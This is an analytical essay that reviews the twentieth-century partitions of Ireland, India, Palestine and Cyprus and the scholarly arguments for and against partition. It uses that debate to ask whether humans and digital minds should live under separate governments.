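# The partitions of Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus as a warning about separating human and digital populations

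## What partition means and how the four countries were divided

Partition is the division of a country by a new political border, usually in the hope of ending a conflict between national, ethnic or religious groups who live there. Britain divided Ireland in 1920 and India in 1947. The United Nations voted to divide Palestine later in 1947, though war settled the actual lines, and in Cyprus a ceasefire line has separated Greek Cypriots from Turkish Cypriots since 1974. Britain had ruled all four territories, and scholars still disagree about whether dividing them saved lives or led to more deaths. Some people who expect computers to host minds with interests of their own have proposed that humans and those minds should live under separate governments, and the partitions of the twentieth century are the nearest thing to a precedent.

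### Partition, secession and population transfer

The political scientist Brendan O'Leary (2006), in *Debating Partition*, defines a political partition as "a fresh political border cut through at least one community's national homeland". The border has to be new, whereas a secession follows an existing boundary, as when East Pakistan became Bangladesh in 1971 within its old provincial limits. The line also has to cross land that some group regards as a single homeland, which helps explain why partition so rarely has everyone's consent.

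In *Drawing the Line, Writing Beyond It*, the introduction to their 2019 book on the British partitions, the historians Dubnov and Robson also require a modern partition to give real political power to local populations that the dividing authority has begun to treat as nations. The division of Poland-Lithuania in the late eighteenth century does not count, because Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the pieces for themselves. Ireland is the first partition on their list, which makes the idea only about a century old. They also quote a later article in which O'Leary adds to the definition that those who carry out a partition claim it will reduce or resolve a conflict. The results can be judged against that claim.

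In a de facto partition, control of a country is divided, but other states do not generally recognise the breakaway part. Northern Cyprus is the standard example. Population transfer, which can happen without partition, is the organised or forced movement of people so that a territory holds mainly one group. Under an agreement made at Lausanne in 1923, Greece and Turkey exchanged most of their Orthodox Christian and Muslim minorities, more than a million people in all, without drawing a new border through either country. Planners have often proposed partition and transfer together.

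The four cases fit O'Leary's definition unevenly. In Ireland and India, a government enacted the division in law. In Palestine, the line on the United Nations map never took effect, and the border formed where the armies stopped. In Cyprus, the division has no general legal recognition.

### The four cases

In 1911 Ireland had about 4.4 million people, roughly three-quarters of them Catholic and one-quarter Protestant. Most Catholics wanted self-government, while most Protestants, who formed a majority only in the north-east, wanted to remain fully within the United Kingdom. Parliament approved Home Rule (self-government inside the United Kingdom) in 1914 but suspended it when war broke out. Republicans staged an armed rising in Dublin in 1916. The pro-independence party Sinn Féin won most Irish seats in 1918 and set up its own parliament, and a guerrilla war followed. Sinn Féin's members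 refused to sit at Westminster, where Parliament passed the Government of Ireland Act in December 1920. The Act provided for one parliament in Belfast for six northern counties and another in Dublin for the remaining twenty-six. Under the Anglo-Irish Treaty of 1921, the twenty-six counties became the Irish Free State, a self-governing dominion, in 1922. In December 1925, after a civil war in the south and a boundary commission that changed nothing, the governments in London, Dublin and Belfast confirmed the existing line. Catholics made up about a third of Northern Ireland's population, which, as O'Leary points out, was a larger share than Protestants had in undivided Ireland. These Catholics were a residual minority, meaning members of one group who remain on the other group's side after a partition. Today the twenty-six counties are the Republic of Ireland and the six are still part of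 the United Kingdom.

India, including the princely states, had about 389 million people in 1941. About two-thirds were Hindu and a quarter Muslim, with a smaller Sikh population concentrated in Punjab. The Indian National Congress wanted a single successor state. The Muslim League under Muhammad Ali Jinnah only took up the claim that Muslims were a separate nation in 1940, and Dubnov and Robson note that historians still debate whether Jinnah wanted a state or a bargaining chip. After Hindu–Muslim killing in Calcutta in 1946, Britain brought forward its departure, leaving a few months to settle everything. The viceroy, Louis Mountbatten, announced the partition plan in June 1947, and Jinnah and the Congress leader Jawaharlal Nehru accepted it over Mohandas Gandhi's objections. Mountbatten maintained that Indians themselves were deciding. Under his rules, which O'Leary sets out, the assemblies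 of Bengal and Punjab each met in two parts, one for the Muslim-majority districts and one for the rest, and a simple majority in either part was enough to divide the province. Most members of the Punjab assembly as a whole voted against division, but it went ahead. Pakistan and India became independent in mid-August, two days before the border was published. Bengal had been 56 per cent Muslim and 44 per cent Hindu, and after division each half had a minority of about 29 per cent. Pakistan's eastern wing later became Bangladesh, and India and Pakistan still dispute Kashmir.

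In Palestine, Jews made up about a tenth of the population in 1920 and about a third by 1947, after immigration that Britain had promised to support in the Balfour Declaration of 1917. Nearly all the rest were Arabs, most of them Muslim. An Arab general strike in 1936 grew into a revolt, and in 1937 a royal commission under Lord Peel recommended separate Arab and Jewish states. The Zionist congress accepted the principle of partition but not the proposed borders, Palestinian Arabs rejected both, and Britain dropped the plan after another inquiry. In 1947 Britain referred the question to the United Nations, where most members of an eleven-state committee recommended partition and a minority preferred a single federal state. That November the General Assembly adopted the majority's plan, which gave 56 per cent of the land to a Jewish state and 43 per cent to an Arab state, and placed Jerusalem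 under international authority. Fighting began at once. Israelis call the 1948 war the War of Independence, and Palestinians call it the *nakba*, or catastrophe. By the armistices of 1949 Israel held about 78 per cent of the territory, Jordan held the West Bank and Egypt held Gaza, and about 750,000 Palestinian Arabs had lost their homes. Israel captured the West Bank and Gaza in 1967. Most members of the United Nations now recognise a State of Palestine, but it does not control the land it claims.

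Cyprus became independent in 1960. Just under four-fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots and just under one-fifth were Turkish Cypriots. Many Greek Cypriots had fought for union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots had responded by demanding partition. The independence treaties ruled out both and made Britain, Greece and Turkey guarantors of the settlement, so each community had a kin state (a state that the same group governs elsewhere) with a claim to intervene. The shared government broke down in fighting in December 1963, and United Nations peacekeepers arrived the next spring. On 15 July 1974 the military regime in Athens backed a coup against the president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkish troops landed five days later. Greek Cypriots call the landing an invasion, while Turkey calls it the Cyprus Peace Operation. After another advance in August the Turkish army held more than a third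 of the island, and in 1983 Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which only Turkey recognises. The Republic of Cyprus, a member of the European Union since 2004, governs the south, and the peacekeepers still patrol the strip between. Diplomats call this a frozen conflict, meaning that large-scale fighting has stopped without an agreed settlement.

### How British officials carried the idea

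Dubnov and Robson trace how a small, closely connected group of British imperial officials carried the idea of partition from one place to another. They took Ireland as a model because partition seemed to have worked there, chiefly in that the war had stopped. The population exchange agreed at Lausanne gave them a method to use alongside partition, since the League of Nations had lent its authority to moving whole communities.

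British policy in Palestine drew on both Ireland and the Greek–Turkish population exchange. The British put down the revolt of 1936 with methods they had developed in Ireland, and they recruited for the Palestine Police from the Black and Tans, a force notorious for its brutality against Irish republicans. Peel, a former secretary of state for India, led the commission that proposed dividing the land and moving people across the new line, about 300,000 Arabs and 1,250 Jews by Dubnov and Robson's count. The commission took the Greek–Turkish exchange as its "instructive precedent". Its report compared partition to surgery on a sick body, an image that advocates of partition have favoured ever since. Reginald Coupland, the Oxford historian who drafted much of the report, went to India with a British constitutional mission in 1942. The United Nations committee of 1947 took inspiration from the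 Peel plan for its own.

Officials knew the Irish case well by the time of Indian independence. History Ireland's *The 1947 partition of India* describes the published British papers on the transfer of power as full of references to Ireland, many of them dire warnings. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), Palestinians and other Arabs opposed the creation of Pakistan because it might become a precedent for dividing Palestine, and Gandhi and Nehru opposed the partition of Palestine because it might become a precedent for India. India and Pakistan both opposed the Palestine plan when the General Assembly voted in November 1947, three months after partition had created Pakistan.

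Dubnov and Robson identify two practices that began in Ireland and recurred in later partitions. The parties treated partition as an interim step towards some later settlement, and they left drawing the border until the end. Cyprus falls outside their study, but Britain considered partition there too. In December 1956 the colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, told the House of Commons that self-determination for such a mixed population would have to include partition among the options.

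Dubnov and Robson go further and call partition a fundamentally imperial idea that originated outside the local conflicts it was supposed to settle. This seems too strong, because although British officials supplied a method, much of the demand came from local movements. O'Leary shows that the leaders of local minorities argued for partition themselves once they had concluded that controlling part of a territory was better than being a minority in the whole. Ulster unionists gave up their fellow unionists in the south, the Muslim League left southern Muslims to fend for themselves, and many Zionists judged a small state better than the hope of a large one.

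The narrower finding, that the cases influenced one another, is well supported. It makes the four failures weaker evidence against partition itself than four independent failures would be. They shared an imperial power, some of the same personnel and a habit of settling the border last, so the fault may lie in how Britain carried out partition. Any successes would be weaker evidence in favor of partition for the same reason. The sample is also small. A reviewer of Dubnov and Robson's book for E-International Relations observed that its three cases leave out most of what specialists would count as twentieth-century partitions and secessions, including Kosovo and Somaliland.

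### One record, two readings

Two scholars compared these same four countries in the late 1990s, after the war in Bosnia had revived the policy debate over partition, and came to opposite conclusions. Kumar (1997), in *The Troubled History of Partition*, argued that partitions have generally incited violence and forced outside powers to intervene again. In her account, great powers have divided countries mainly so that they could leave, and then found that they could not. She saw the Dayton agreement of 1995, which ended the Bosnian war by splitting the country into two largely self-governing entities, as part of the same pattern, and thought it should remind people of Cyprus.

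In *When All Else Fails*, Kaufmann (1998) argued that separation is the lesser evil when violence between groups has become so severe that more is almost certain. According to O'Leary, Kaufmann saw Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus as confirming that partition reduces violence and makes its return less likely, and argued that the resulting states were no less democratic than their predecessors.

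Two writers can read the same record differently because whether partition reduced the killing in Punjab or Palestine depends on how much killing there would have been without it, which has to be estimated. A writer who expects that an undivided India would have slid into a longer civil war will see the events of 1947 as terrible but better than the alternative. One who thinks the haste and the new border set off the violence will blame partition for the same deaths.

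### Digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and may have interests of its own. It could be a trained AI system or an emulation of a human brain. An upload is an emulation made by copying the structure of one particular person's brain, so it might begin with that person's memories, attachments and claims. Nobody has yet made an upload of a human being, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI system has interests.

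If digital minds come to exist in large numbers, they and biological humans may want different things from the same laws, land and energy supply, and each may have reason to fear the other's power. A human–digital partition would address this by giving the two populations separate territories and governments. The Peel Commission reasoned similarly when it judged that two communities with irreconcilable aims could not share one state. Would separate jurisdictions reduce conflict between humans and digital minds, or create new disputes?

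## The argument that separating hostile populations brings peace

The modern case for partition took shape in the early 1990s, as American scholars of international relations watched Yugoslavia break up. Donald Horowitz, an authority on ethnic conflict, had already suggested in 1985 that groups who cannot live together in one state might do better in several, even if people had to move (quoted in Sambanis, *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, 2000). The later writers tried to explain why mixed populations might fight even when most people on both sides wanted peace, and why moving them apart should stop the fighting.

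### The ethnic security dilemma

Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, took an idea that scholars had developed for states and applied it to ethnic groups. A state that arms itself for safety alarms its neighbours, who arm in turn, and all of them may end up less safe. Groups inside a working state mostly escape this problem because the government polices everyone. When an empire or a federation collapses, each group must protect itself. In an ethnic security dilemma, no authority protects two groups that live intermingled, so each group's steps to defend itself threaten the other, and each can gain an advantage by striking first.

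Posen argues that newly independent groups usually have few heavy weapons, so their strength depends on how many committed infantry they can raise, and commitment depends on solidarity. Infantry who can defend a town can also attack one, and the neighbours cannot tell which their leaders intend, so each group comes to see the other's solidarity as a military danger. Its leaders look to history for evidence of the other side's intentions, but most of what they have is oral tradition and political speeches, which favour the worst interpretation. They then use the press and broadcasting to strengthen solidarity on their own side, which frightens the neighbours further.

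Geography can make attack more attractive than defence. Members of one group often live in small pockets surrounded by the other, which an enemy could besiege and which cannot help one another. Others in their group may decide that only a fast offensive will save them, while the surrounding population may suspect them of being a fifth column. Small armed bands add to the danger because they achieve more by attacking than by defending. A few dozen men with machine guns and mortars can terrify unarmed villagers into leaving, but they are too few to guard all their own group's villages.

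A group that is better armed but expects to lose its lead also has a reason to fight now. Posen adds that United Nations peacekeeping tends to reward fighting early, because the UN usually arranges a ceasefire where the armies stand, which protects the gains of whichever side has done better.

A stranded minority's effect on the risk of war depends partly on its kin state. If the kin state is close by and will stay strong, it can rescue the minority later and has no need to attack early. War is more likely when the kin state could mount a rescue now but expects to lose the ability. Posen thought Serbia was in this position in 1991, because Serbs in Croatia lived in scattered pockets and Serbia could expect to lose its large military advantage once Croatia won recognition and built an army. He thought Russia's position towards Ukraine was safer. Most of the 12 million Russians in Ukraine lived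 in large areas, many of them near the border, Russia had at least three times Ukraine's population, and there were nuclear weapons on both territories.

Posen warned that Russian nationalists might grow more assertive once the last nuclear weapon had left Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, long after Ukraine had given up the weapons. But Russia was still the stronger state and, unlike Serbia, did not face a closing window to attack. Fear for a stranded minority can explain some attacks by kin states, but evidently not all.

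Posen suggested that hostile groups discuss their rival histories, that outsiders consider arming vulnerable groups, and that Ukraine give up its nuclear weapons slowly. He did not recommend partition, but other writers concluded that hostile groups should live apart.

### A district of mixed villages

To see how the dilemma works, suppose a district has twenty villages of 1,000 people each. Reds are 80 per cent of the population in twelve villages, and Greens are 80 per cent in the other eight. A river with three crossings runs through the middle of the district, and both groups live on both banks.

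| | West bank | East bank |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Red villages | 7 | 5 |
| Mostly Green villages | 3 | 5 |
| Red residents | 6,200 | 5,000 |
| Green residents | 3,800 | 5,000 |

The police leave. Each mostly Red village raises ten volunteers and each mostly Green village raises fifteen, which gives each side 120. Suppose thirty raiders can empty one of the other group's villages if it has fewer than thirty guards. If all the volunteers stay at home, every village is open to attack, since none has more than fifteen guards. If the Reds form four bands of thirty instead, they can empty four Green villages in one night. The volunteers from those villages flee with their families, so the Greens lose sixty fighters and can send out only two bands in reply, instead of the four they could have sent the day before. The Greens would gain about as much by attacking first. If they emptied four Red villages,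 the Reds would lose forty fighters and have enough left for two full bands.

This can happen even if nobody in the district hates anyone. A Red leader who wants only to be left alone, and who thinks the Greens probably want the same, still has to consider what will happen if he waits and is wrong about them.

The Greens may also have a kin state across the nearest border. If its army can reach the district in two days, and will still be able to in ten years, the Greens can safely wait and the Reds have good reason to leave them alone. If the Reds are about to buy artillery that would block the road, the Green state has to invade soon or lose the chance.

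Suppose instead that all the Reds live on the west bank and all the Greens on the east. Each side can post forty volunteers at each crossing. If one defender at a crossing can hold off three attackers, forty can stop the other side's entire force of 120, so neither side gains by attacking first. Neither side has stranded villagers to rescue. This arrangement requires 5,000 Reds and 3,800 Greens, 44 per cent of the district's population, to leave their homes.

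The result depends on the river favouring the defender. If both sides had long-range artillery instead of raiding bands, they could threaten each other across the river about as easily as when they lived in the same villages.

### Kaufmann's theory of how ethnic wars end

Posen mainly studied how these wars begin, while Kaufmann (1996), in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, asked how they end. He argued that the solution need not depend on the cause, because the fighting itself creates new obstacles to peace. He disagreed with people who hoped to end ethnic wars by brokering power-sharing governments, by putting a country under international administration while outsiders rebuilt the state, or by encouraging wider civic identities in place of ethnic ones.

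Kaufmann's argument starts from the claim that war hardens identities. In an ordinary political dispute, people can change sides or stay out of it. In an ethnic war, gunmen choose their victims by group, so a villager who feels no loyalty to her group still needs its protection. Leaders who appeal across the ethnic line lose their audience and come to seem naive or treacherous. In a passage that O'Leary quotes, Kaufmann wrote that "the war itself destroys the possibilities for ethnic cooperation". If so, a power-sharing settlement requires people to trust neighbours they learned to fear during the war.

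The next premise, from Posen, is that when the two groups live among each other, both have motives to attack. Each wants to rescue its own people from enemy territory and clear the enemy out of its own territory. Johnson (2010), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, quotes Kaufmann's description of the incentive to "kill or drive out enemy populations before the enemy does the same". A ceasefire alone leaves both motives in place, because the same people still live in vulnerable villages.

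Kaufmann concluded that an ethnic war cannot end until the groups live in separate, mostly homogeneous areas that each can defend. Once they do, he argued, there is nobody left to rescue or expel, and taking more land brings in hostile people without making anyone safer. He urged other countries to protect people while they moved and to stop trying to restore mixed states that war had broken. In his view, partitioning a country with a new border did nothing to reduce the killing unless the groups were also separated, and separation could work even if the resulting areas never became sovereign states.

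The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the weakest premise is probably that hardened identities are permanent. Kaufmann's argument requires people to keep fearing each other for years after the fighting stops, long enough for any shared government to fail. That may be true of only some wars, and the theory offers no obvious way to tell which ones in advance.

By 1998 Kaufmann supported separation only in extreme cases, where mass killing was almost certain. O'Leary doubts that he kept to this limit. On O'Leary's reading, Kaufmann also regarded separation as a sensible precaution wherever mixed populations were merely capable of massacre, which is true of almost any two groups. If the limit holds, the theory applies to groups already at war or on the brink of it, and gives little support to separating groups that might fight one day. No one can yet say more of humans and digital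 minds than that they might.

Kaufmann's favourable reading of the four partitions follows from this theory. On this view, the mixed, frightened populations of Punjab and Palestine would have fought even without partition, and later violence should be worst where the border left large minorities behind. Northern Ireland, with its large Catholic minority, had about thirty years of violence from the late 1960s. In Cyprus, where almost everyone had moved to their own group's side by the mid-1970s, large-scale fighting did not resume.

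### Bosnia and the case for organised transfer

Advocates of partition first pressed the argument on policymakers over Bosnia, where Muslims, Serbs and Croats had been at war since 1992. Western mediators were promoting the Vance–Owen plan, which would have kept Bosnia as one country with ten provinces drawn largely on ethnic lines. In March 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *Shrink Bosnia to Save It* that the plan had already failed. That June, Mearsheimer and Pape (1993) proposed three separate states in *The Answer*. The Muslim state would have about 35 per cent of the land in one compact block around Sarajevo, with borders along rivers and mountain ridges that its army could hold. The Serb state would have 45 per cent and could join Serbia, and the Croat state would have 20 per cent and could join Croatia. People left in a minority by the new borders could move under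 United Nations protection.

The obvious objection was that moving people would injure innocents. Mearsheimer and Pape replied that armed men were already moving them, and that even the Vance–Owen plan would drive minorities out of provinces assigned to other groups. "Transfer is a fact", they wrote, and the only choice left was whether to organise it or leave it to the ethnic cleansers. Kaufmann later generalised the point, arguing that ethnic wars always separate the communities and that governments can only influence how. This is the strongest part of the case, because if people are going to lose their homes anyway, it is better that they leave on buses under escort than be driven out by gunmen.

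The plan still required more war, because Mearsheimer and Pape expected the Bosnian Serbs to refuse it. They proposed that Western countries arm and train the Muslims while Western aircraft held off Serb offensives, and later support Muslim attacks until the Serbs gave way. They thought this would be less demanding than imposing Vance–Owen, which they estimated would take 400,000 NATO troops. They answered the criticism that force would increase the violence by saying that the violence was just as likely to continue without it. They also agreed that there was some merit in the complaint that dividing Bosnia would leave the conflict in Kosovo unresolved.

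The Dayton agreement of 1995 created a Serb Republic and a Muslim–Croat Federation. Mearsheimer and Van Evera (1995), in *When Peace Means War*, called it a veiled partition. The Serb Republic and the Federation would each keep an army, neither army could enter the other side's territory, and there would be barely any central government above them. They objected that Dayton left the Croats and Muslims together. The Bosnian Croats had 50,000 soldiers, their own taxes and schools, and Croatian passports. Mearsheimer and Van Evera expected them to break away, and thought fighting would almost certainly resume unless someone arranged the separation in advance. Later in the decade, in *The Only Exit From Bosnia*, Mearsheimer still favored partition, calling it "an ugly answer" but far better than Dayton's violent collapse.

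That collapse had not happened by the agreement's thirtieth anniversary in 2025. Croat parties still complained about the Federation and Serb leaders still threatened to secede, but nobody had gone back to war. Foreign troops had stayed throughout, in smaller numbers after the first years, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. Even so, two of the leading advocates of separation had made a firm forecast about a partly mixed population, and it had not come true.

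### Whether the new border needs sovereignty

Kaufmann's original theory did not require sovereignty. According to Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009), in *What's in a Line?*, he later joined the political scientist Alexander Downes in arguing that the new borders also need legal recognition. Downes had drawn on Palestine, Bosnia and Kosovo to argue that partition was better than power-sharing, and also better than separating the groups while giving one of them autonomy inside the old state.

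A group has good reason to want recognition as a state, because autonomy depends on the goodwill of a central government it has just been fighting. Between 1987 and 1990, for example, Slobodan Milošević ended the self-government that Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution had given Kosovo and Vojvodina. A recognised state can keep an army and sign alliances, and a neighbour that sends troops across its border counts as invading another country.

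Chapman and Roeder (2007) gave a different reason in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*. They argued that two separate governments have fewer matters to negotiate. Leaders who share a state after a civil war, or who divide its powers between a capital and a region, have to keep bargaining over taxes, police and courts, and any of these disputes can turn violent. Chapman and Roeder argued that after wars between rival national movements, full partition was more likely than other settlements to keep the peace and to leave people under democratic rule. They found no such benefit in settlements short of full partition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl dispute the statistical claim about full partition.

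Chapman and Roeder's theory is hard to reconcile with Kaufmann's 1996 article. Kaufmann thought that enclaves without sovereignty could end a conflict, while Chapman and Roeder's theory counts them as half-measures. The two theories therefore imply opposite conclusions about northern Cyprus, which has separation without recognition. Some researchers outside political science think peace requires even less separation than Kaufmann did. *Ethnic Violence*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute, claims that clear internal boundaries with local autonomy are enough for peace, and that fully integrated populations can live in peace too.

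### How complete the separation has to be

Johnson agrees with Kaufmann that the location of populations matters most, but he accepts only part of the original theory. He studied migration and violence in Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in the war of 1992–93. He concluded that separating the groups can prevent a new war after the first one has stopped, provided that the separation is almost complete, but does not end a war already under way.

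The trouble comes from the minority left behind. A new state is usually weak and has to establish its authority over everyone inside its borders, including a minority that may not want to belong to it. The minority can seek help from its former state, which may still claim the territory. The dispute then involves three parties instead of the two the planners had hoped for, and an attempt to collect taxes or post police in a minority district can restart the fighting. There is much less to fight over if the minority is very small or gone. Johnson compared Georgia, where violence returned after the division, with Moldova, where it did not, to trace how mixed settlement and state-building combine.

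He also points to a problem with separating groups as a precaution. Research on how civil wars start has repeatedly found that groups concentrated in one region are more likely to rebel than groups spread across a country. Concentration makes it easier for them to raise an army and to imagine a state of their own. Separating two groups who have never fought could therefore give each the means to start a war, even if separating groups after a war helps to prevent another.

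### Whether the argument can fail a test

O'Leary sorts the arguments for partition into five types:

- The historicist argument is that ethnic conflict ends in partition anyway, so governments should hurry it along and reduce the pain. O'Leary puts Mearsheimer and Pape here.
- The "last resort" argument is that partition is justified when the alternative is genocide or mass expulsion. Arguments from the security dilemma usually take this form.
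- The cost-benefit argument is that partition offers a better chance of reducing conflict than the existing borders do, even if nobody expects genocide.
- The "better tomorrow" argument is that the separated groups will become more stable and democratic, and will get on better, like a couple after a divorce.
- The "rigorous end" argument is that where a partition failed, those who carried it out did not separate the groups thoroughly enough.

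O'Leary thinks evidence can test these arguments only in part, though he does not dismiss them as excuses for taking land. The historicist argument, for example, holds only if segregation inevitably leads to the break-up of states, and much segregation does not. The "rigorous end" argument troubles him most. Its supporters can say that Northern Ireland kept too many Catholics, that Pakistan began with too many Hindus and Sikhs, and that Israel after 1948 still had too many Arabs. Since every real partition leaves somebody on the wrong side, they can explain away any disaster, and O'Leary concludes that the argument is probably not testable.

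The claim can be tested, as long as its defenders decide what counts as thorough separation before seeing the outcomes. O'Leary himself assumes that these writers expect more violence where populations are more mixed, and that expectation could prove false. Johnson built an index of how completely each partition separated the groups, and used it to compare the ethnic civil wars that ended between 1945 and 2004. If nearly complete separations had failed as often as partial ones, that would have counted against his theory.

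If only near-complete separation works, however, its advocates have to defend removing nearly everyone and show that real governments can do it. In the invented district, a transfer that moved nine in ten of the people on the wrong bank would still leave 880 behind, and on Johnson's account the next war could start over them. The more failures advocates blame on incomplete separation, the less reason they have to expect the next government to complete it.

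## The argument that partition makes conflict worse

Kaufmann proposes a border as the remedy for mixed, frightened populations. Critics of partition think the prospect of a border often caused the fear. O'Leary groups the case against partition into seven objections: it breaks up a national homeland, it overlooks the chance of shared government, nobody can carry it out justly, it increases violence, it rarely produces homogeneous states, it damages the states it creates, and it leaves awkward borders. Some of these objections are moral and would stand even if partition saved lives, but most are predictions that could turn out to be false.

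### How the threat of a border can start the fighting

In Posen's account, the security dilemma begins when a government collapses. O'Leary argues that it can begin earlier, when an empire, a state or a state-backed militia credibly threatens to divide the country. Each group then has a reason to seize as much land as it can before the new border is settled, and the quickest way to secure a mixed area is to drive the other group out. He calls this a "self-fulfilling security dilemma" because the people who propose partition in response to the danger have helped to create it.

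In the invented district of twenty villages, announcing a partition could be enough to give both groups a reason to attack. The east bank has 5,000 Reds and 5,000 Greens. Suppose the police are still at work and nobody has attacked anyone. The government then announces that in three months it will divide the district, giving each bank to whichever group has more people there on the day. If the Reds drove the 800 Greens out of one mostly Green village, they would win the east bank by 5,000 to 4,200. The Greens could win it in the same way. Before the announcement, such a raid would have gained no territory, because the same government would have ruled the bank whoever lived there. Now even a leader who hates violence has to worry that the other side will raid first.

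People would have less reason to drive others out if the government relied on an old census, because expulsions would not change the figures. Mountbatten's rules for dividing Punjab and Bengal used the 1941 census. But people will still fight for land if they expect the final line to depend on who holds it, and in Palestine the line followed the armies' positions.

Campbell (2001) argued in *Apartheid Cartography* that international peace plans for Bosnia encouraged violence because they assumed neat ethnic divisions that did not match how people lived. In January 1993, after mediators presented the Vance–Owen map, Bosnian Croat leaders ordered Muslim army units in the provinces marked for Croats to accept Croat command or leave. By April, Croats and Muslims, who had mostly been allies against the Serbs, were at war in central Bosnia.

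Advocates of partition say that separation can bring irreconcilable parties to the negotiating table, according to Singh's summary in *Kosovo* (2004). O'Leary made a similar suggestion in print in 1989, that the threat of redrawing Northern Ireland's border might push its parties into a settlement. He later wrote that he should not have published the suggestion, and he came to believe that such threats usually provoke expulsions instead. His evidence from the four cases includes the violence in Northern Ireland between 1920 and 1922 and the Calcutta killings of 1946, which Sumantra Bose attributed to the growing possibility of partition.

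Kaufmann, a defender of partition, blamed the large-scale violence in Ireland, India and Palestine on Britain's departure and the loss of its soldiers and police, rather than on partition. He attributed the disaster in Punjab to a failure to protect refugees. O'Leary replied that handing power to one central government would have caused less fear than creating two. That is plausible, but a single Indian government might have faced a revolt from Muslims who refused to accept it.

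Defenders of partition answer this and most other objections mainly with Kaufmann's argument that the alternative would have been bloodier. O'Leary objects to how Kaufmann counts the deaths. Kaufmann pointed out that violence between the communities in Cyprus killed only 12 people from 1974 to 1998, but a count that starts after the invasion leaves out the thousands who died in it.

### Kumar's comparison

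Kumar (1999), in *Divide and Fall?*, argued against partition by comparing Bosnia with the four earlier divisions. She made the causal claim most directly in a later essay, writing that "partition aims have been a motivating element in the descent to war" and that negotiations towards partition usually foreshadow the fighting (quoted in *Settling Partition Hostilities*, a 2008 series of blog posts about the essay by Americans for Bosnia). She thought the danger was low when the departing area already held mostly one group, but high when someone tried to carve a single-group state out of a mixed area, because that always involved forcing people to leave.

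Kumar charges that great powers divide countries in order to leave, a practice she calls "divide and quit", a phrase borrowed from Penderel Moon, a British civil servant in India. A wish to leave may explain why officials acted so hastily, but it does not show that partition was the wrong policy, since a government can do the right thing for selfish reasons.

The sequence Kumar describes has a similar weakness as evidence. Partition talks that come before a war may have caused it, or the negotiators may have turned to partition because they saw war coming. Her cases all ended in some form of division, so they cannot show how often equally tense countries stayed at peace when nobody proposed a border.

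Kumar's forecast that outside powers in Bosnia would "divide and be forced to stay" has held up better than Mearsheimer's prediction of collapse. *The paradox of ethnic partition*, a study of Bosnia and Kosovo, suggests why outsiders might be unable to leave. Once each group governs its own defensible territory, hardline nationalists keep winning elections and the central government weakens. Wartime militia leaders gain control of public money and have reasons to prolong the conflict. Mearsheimer and Van Evera could answer that this is an argument against stopping at partial separation.

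*Pros and cons of partition*, the Irish Times' review of Kumar's book, criticised her for offering no alternative policy. It also pointed out that partition had provided a lasting means of containment in Cyprus, Ireland and India. Containment falls short of the peace that advocates of partition promise, but a foreign minister facing a war might well accept it.

### Why one partition may encourage another war

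A partition can also affect countries far from the one it divides. Fearon (2004), in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, argued that if powerful states support partition once a war has become terrible enough, they set a level of violence at which separatists can get a state. Leaders who want a state then have a reason to reach that level. Raising it would leave that incentive in place, but they would have to fight a bloodier war. His deliberately absurd example is Staten Island, where a majority voted in 1993 to leave New York City. If gunmen there began killing officials, and other countries gave the island a seat at the United Nations in response, armed groups around the world would try the same thing.

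Fearon thought this had happened in Kosovo, where Albanians had been debating whether to resist Serbian rule peacefully or by force. After Dayton gave the Bosnian Serbs something close to independence, the Kosovo Liberation Army began a guerrilla campaign and deliberately provoked Serbian attacks, and in 1999 NATO intervened on its side. He acknowledged that other things helped, including weapons from Albania, where order had collapsed.

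Kaufmann dealt with the problem in one sentence of his 1996 article, writing that governments inflict such heavy losses on groups that try to secede that only those with no viable alternative attempt it. Fearon answered that ethnic groups seldom decide together to rebel, since small factions often start the insurgency and leave everyone else to suffer the government's response. He added that even if a whole group did decide together, the prospect of foreign help would make rebellion more attractive.

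Of 708 ethnic minorities that Fearon counted in 161 countries, at least 100 had members who took part in significant rebellion between 1945 and 1998. If better prospects of foreign support raised that share by one percentage point, there would be about seven more rebellions. Fearon did not measure how strongly separatists respond to such prospects, so the size of the effect is unknown. He also thought that ambitious leaders could turn many more cultural differences into claims to nationhood, in which case redrawing borders could never satisfy every nation.

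His other concern was relations between states. Since the 1950s the major powers had mostly refrained from changing borders by force, each expecting the others to do the same. Fearon compared this restraint to an arms control agreement. If powerful countries began dividing weaker ones, every state would have more reason to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Vladimir Putin cited Western recognition of Kosovo as a precedent. This may have been a pretext, but it is one we would expect if Fearon was right.

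The argument applies mainly to partitions that outsiders impose, and is much weaker when the state losing territory agrees. Fearon would accept other countries pressing for an agreed partition where a government refused to meet international standards on minority rights. He admitted that rebels might then provoke abuses to qualify for this support.

### What kind of states partition produces

Horowitz thought separation might sometimes help, but he doubted that partition would produce ethnically homogeneous states. O'Leary thinks this doubt needs qualifying. The Irish Free State was more Catholic than undivided Ireland, Israel was more Jewish than Palestine had been, and both parts of Cyprus became far more uniform than the island had been before 1974.

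He defends a narrower claim, that a border alone seldom separates national groups. None of the European states created after the First World War came close to containing a single nation. In the seven that survived the Second World War in some form, the minority share of the population fell from 25 per cent in the 1930s to 7.2 per cent in the 1970s. Border changes explain only a small part of the fall, and genocide, expulsion and assimilation explain the rest. Kaufmann would agree that a border is not enough.

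Partition may also damage the new states' economies by cutting railways and canals, separating factories from their markets and encouraging smuggling. O'Leary notes that planners who divided a country often went on to propose institutions to reconnect it, such as a Council of Ireland and an economic union for Palestine. Political damage is another common prediction. Sceptics cited by Chapman and Roeder expect new majorities to take away the rights of new minorities, and weak institutions to lead to military coups. In O'Leary's four cases, Ireland, India, Israel and the Greek Cypriot south did better than their counterparts across the border. Kaufmann denied that democracy had suffered.

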